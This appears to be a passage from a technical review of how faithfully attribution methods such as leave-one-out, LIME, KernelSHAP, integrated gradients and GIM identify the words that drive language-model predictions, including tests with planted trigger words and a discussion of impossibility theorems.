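In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to training texts so that the tokens determined the label. After checking that the classifier had learned this shortcut, they tested whether each attribution method ranked those tokens first. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly on BERT and LSTM classifiers, even with the simplest shortcuts.

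Delaunay planted rules in the question instead of the training data. The texts were routine medical notes that the models would normally class as not urgent. The question included an instruction to class a note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The methods removed words only from the note, so the rule stayed in place.

There were 86 cases, each with two types of question. Delaunay scored the methods only where the model had followed the rule. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so 33.7 per cent of the time, and the four larger ones between 88.4 and 96.5 per cent. Where there were k triggers, the table shows the share of the k top-ranked words that were real triggers. It combines results from the four smallest models.

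| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One code word, with an inactive decoy | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two, both present | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Any of three, all present | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Both of two required | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for up to 512 subsets of the words. The "either" rule recreates the redundancy model in a real network. When Delaunay removed one of the two triggers, the model's probability stayed between 0.97 and 0.999, which left little change for leave-one-out to measure.

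LIME did poorly with three triggers even though it also removes many words at once. It gives more weight to versions close to the intact text, where a second trigger is usually still present. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to nearly full and nearly empty texts. In a 20-word note, the one-word subsets together get about five times the total weight of the ten-word subsets. A trigger that appears alone has its full effect, which probably explains why KernelSHAP identified all the triggers.

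Two triggers get the same Shapley values under an "either" rule as under a "both" rule, so Delaunay also computed the Shapley interaction index for pairs among the top-ranked words, using at most 64 runs per text. The interaction should be negative for an "either" rule and positive for a "both" rule.

| Rule | Correct pairs and signs, from probabilities | Correct pairs and signs, from log odds |
|---|---|---|
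| Either of two | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two | 100% | 92.0% |

Log odds helped with redundant triggers because probabilities flatten out near 1. For the "both" rule, log odds were slightly worse because they magnify tiny changes in probabilities near 0.

The second difference in the intact text recovered the three-trigger rule in only 3.6 per cent of cases on either scale. This is expected, because the third trigger keeps the output high whatever happens to the other two. Recovering this rule requires averaging over contexts, as the index does.

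These tests measure whether a method finds the right words, but not whether its scores are the right size. Code words are also much more clear-cut than ordinary evidence. Delaunay didn't test gradient methods.

### Removing one word or many

Delaunay compared the same methods on 100 ordinary texts with the smallest model, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and both curves. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. The next table gives the results for the three-way e-SNLI task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Logit SHAP" is KernelSHAP fitted to log odds instead of probabilities.

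| Method | Comprehensiveness, log odds | Sufficiency | Area, deletion | Area, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4.14 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 4.80 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Logit SHAP | 4.93 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
| Random ranking | 1.50 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

The methods that remove many words together did better on comprehensiveness and deletion. On this question, however, leave-one-out beat both LIME and logit SHAP on sufficiency and had the best insertion curve. The sufficiency result contradicts Delaunay's claim that methods that remove many words together consistently did better on that measure. The claim does hold for the medical notes, where leave-one-out had the worst sufficiency apart from the random ranking.

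A method scores well on comprehensiveness and deletion if it finds several words whose joint removal strongly affects the prediction, but leave-one-out removes only one word at a time. Sufficiency and insertion measure how well a few words support the prediction without the others. Leave-one-out did well on sufficiency and insertion for e-SNLI even though it never tests words in isolation, so many of the words it ranked highly must also have supported the prediction on their own.

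The choice of scale introduces another circularity. Over four models, logit SHAP was significantly better than KernelSHAP when Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in log odds, the scale logit SHAP was fitted to. There was no significant difference when comprehensiveness was measured in probabilities. The log-odds result is more relevant for explaining why evidence accumulates, and the probability result for explaining changes in the displayed probability.

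Scoring the model's own tokens instead of whole words made little difference, changing the averages by at most 0.03 for every method. This suggests it's safe to score whole words, at least for these models, but it doesn't show whether scoring phrases would make more of a difference.

The medical notes also included sentences that Delaunay wrote so that they would determine the correct answer, such as one reporting dangerously low blood pressure. Among correctly classified notes, about 55 per cent of leave-one-out's top words came from these sentences, compared with 48 per cent for KernelSHAP and 33 per cent for a random ranking. Leave-one-out therefore did better than KernelSHAP on this test, although it had trailed on comprehensiveness.

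The two results are compatible. The sentences determine the correct answer, but a model can reach that answer from other words that tend to occur with it. In one note, KernelSHAP gave its second-highest score to "emergency", which appears in the note's opening sentence and not in the sentences with the medical evidence. If the model used that word, a faithful method should rank it highly and would lose points on this test for doing so.

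### Words, pairs or spans?

Tests that remove the top-scored units are unfair when the units differ in length, because removing five phrases deletes more text than removing five words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) corrected for this when comparing single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. The two members of each pair came from different parts of the input.

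For each text, they counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, then took enough top tokens or token pairs to reach the same count. The models were BERT and BART, another transformer of similar size, each fine-tuned on SNLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims. The scores came from Shapley values, attention or IG, giving 12 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method.

To find spans, the researchers treated tokens as points in a network, with the token-pair scores as the strengths of the links. An algorithm grouped strongly linked tokens, and adjacent tokens in a group formed a span. Because the score of a span pair is an average of the token-pair scores inside it, the comparison tests whether selecting words in spans helps, not whether a method can score a phrase as a whole.

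Their tests recorded whether the label changed, rather than how much the probability changed. Comprehensiveness was the share of tests in which masking the selected tokens changed the label, and sufficiency was the share in which keeping only those tokens preserved it. By these definitions, higher is better for both.

| Unit | Most comprehensive | Most sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
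| Token pairs | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Span pairs | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Sun and colleagues explain that spans include some words that hardly affect the prediction. When the number of tokens is fixed, those words take the place of more important ones, which lowers comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute the spans' better sufficiency to coherence.

A coherent span may help because the model uses it as a unit, or only because the model handles a readable fragment better than scattered words between mask tokens. The test can't separate these explanations. The sufficiency result also needs some caution because the captions of the paper's detailed charts state that lower values are better, which contradicts the paper's definition of sufficiency.

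Sun and colleagues also tested prediction more directly by training a second model to reproduce the first model's answers, with the top tokens or spans marked in the text. Span pairs helped the second model most in 9 of the 12 combinations and improved its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points compared with no explanations.

This comes close to measuring what a reader wants from an explanation. But the second model also received explanations for the new texts it was tested on, and the choice of marked words can reveal the answer, although the researchers argue that marking words in the input adds no information that could do so. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a case, in which a system highlights punctuation when the model is wrong. Similarly, if one label usually comes with marks on verbs and another with marks on nouns, the second model can learn that pattern without learning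 how the first model uses either.

### Why softmax attention can mislead gradients

Comparisons between removal and gradients are rarer than comparisons within each family. Jourdan and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Fel and colleagues, which found removal more faithful than IG, gradient times input and two other gradient methods on both an LSTM and BERT. Removal was also more faithful than Fel and colleagues' own method, so a preference for their own work can't explain the result.

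Gradients have a specific weakness in large language models, which Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. The softmax turns a raw number for each position into an attention weight. The weights add up to 1, so when one shrinks, the others grow. If another position holds the same information, the output hardly changes.

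Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.90. Removing the first position raises the weights of the others to 0.82 and 0.18, so the output is still 0.82. Removing the first two positions lowers it to 0.

The gradient shows the same problem. With respect to position j's raw number, it is

gradient = sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is an attention weight and g is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the example, the g values are 1, 1 and 0. The first two positions cancel out in the sum, which leaves 0.45 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.045, although the two positions together supply the entire output. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

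Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to backpropagation:

1. It flattens the attention weights before computing the softmax gradient. In the example, this gives weights of about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.19, so the contrast with the third position counts for more.
2. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. This divisor rescales each token's vector, so when one contribution shrinks, the others grow and partly make up for it.
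3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values that both depend on the input.

The third change corrects double counting. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the product twice, once through the query and once through the key.

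Edin and colleagues compared GIM with older gradient methods on six datasets, using seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives comprehensiveness on film reviews for four of the models. The researchers had no version of AttnLRP for Gemma.

| Method | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
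| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| GIM | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

IG had higher comprehensiveness than gradient times input in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and lower in 13. On the smaller Qwen model, IG's comprehensiveness was close to 0 on five of the six datasets. AttnLRP beat IG in 29 of the 30 combinations that included both. GIM's lead over AttnLRP was much less clear, with 17 wins, 9 losses and 4 ties.

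Self-repair probably isn't the main reason for IG's bad results. In the redundancy model, averaging the gradient along the path was enough to give both synonyms credit. The researchers' tests of GIM's parts also support this. On film reviews with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.78 with or without the attention change, but it fell to 0.49 without the layer normalisation change and to 0.62 without the halving. The attention change also made the smallest difference to comprehensiveness on most other combinations of model and dataset.

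GIM was also partly tuned to the tests it passes. Edin and colleagues chose its change to attention by trial and error, aiming to imitate joint removal and produce faithful explanations. They set the strength of that change using one of the models on two of the six datasets. They also concede that joint effects aren't always the right target. A developer who wants to know what happens if one word is removed needs that word's individual effect, however small.

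They left out removal methods because these took too much computation. Shilpika and colleagues compared both removal and gradient methods on six language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested removal, LIME, a method that substitutes plausible words, gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, and their own score. They evaluated these methods using infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

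They conclude that their own score beat the other methods or came close in most cases, which doesn't settle whether removal beats gradients. With only seven prompts, a difference between removal and gradient methods could easily come from the choice of prompts. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of dropping them, which resembles their own method of averaging over replacements.

### What complete scores cannot guarantee

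*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that scores from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for inferring some kinds of model behaviour. Linear here means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The theorem covers both IG and the Shapley value.

An input can get the same score in two models that respond in opposite directions when it increases slightly. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the models f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x² both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −2, so a slight increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

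Inferring from the score that the output will rise is correct for the first model and wrong for the second, while the opposite inference is correct only for the second. A model with more inputs can be a sum of such functions, one per input, and by linearity the same argument applies to each function.

The theorem assumes that the user has only the scores and that the class of possible models contains both kinds of function, a condition neural networks easily meet. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that scores for trained networks are usually useless. In Delaunay's audit, for instance, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness was about three times that of a random ranking.

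The example uses small changes in a number, but the same problem arises with whole words, which people who study text usually care about. The redundancy model has the same Shapley values as a model that adds 0.5 per synonym, so a user can't tell from a synonym's score whether removing that synonym will lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the one-number example, one extra run at x = 1.01 shows which way the output moves. In the synonym example, one run without "superb" is enough. This works when the question specifies the change to the input, such as whether deleting a certain phrase would reverse the label. "Which words matter?" doesn't specify a change, so the user first has to decide what counts as removing a word and which other words should stay.
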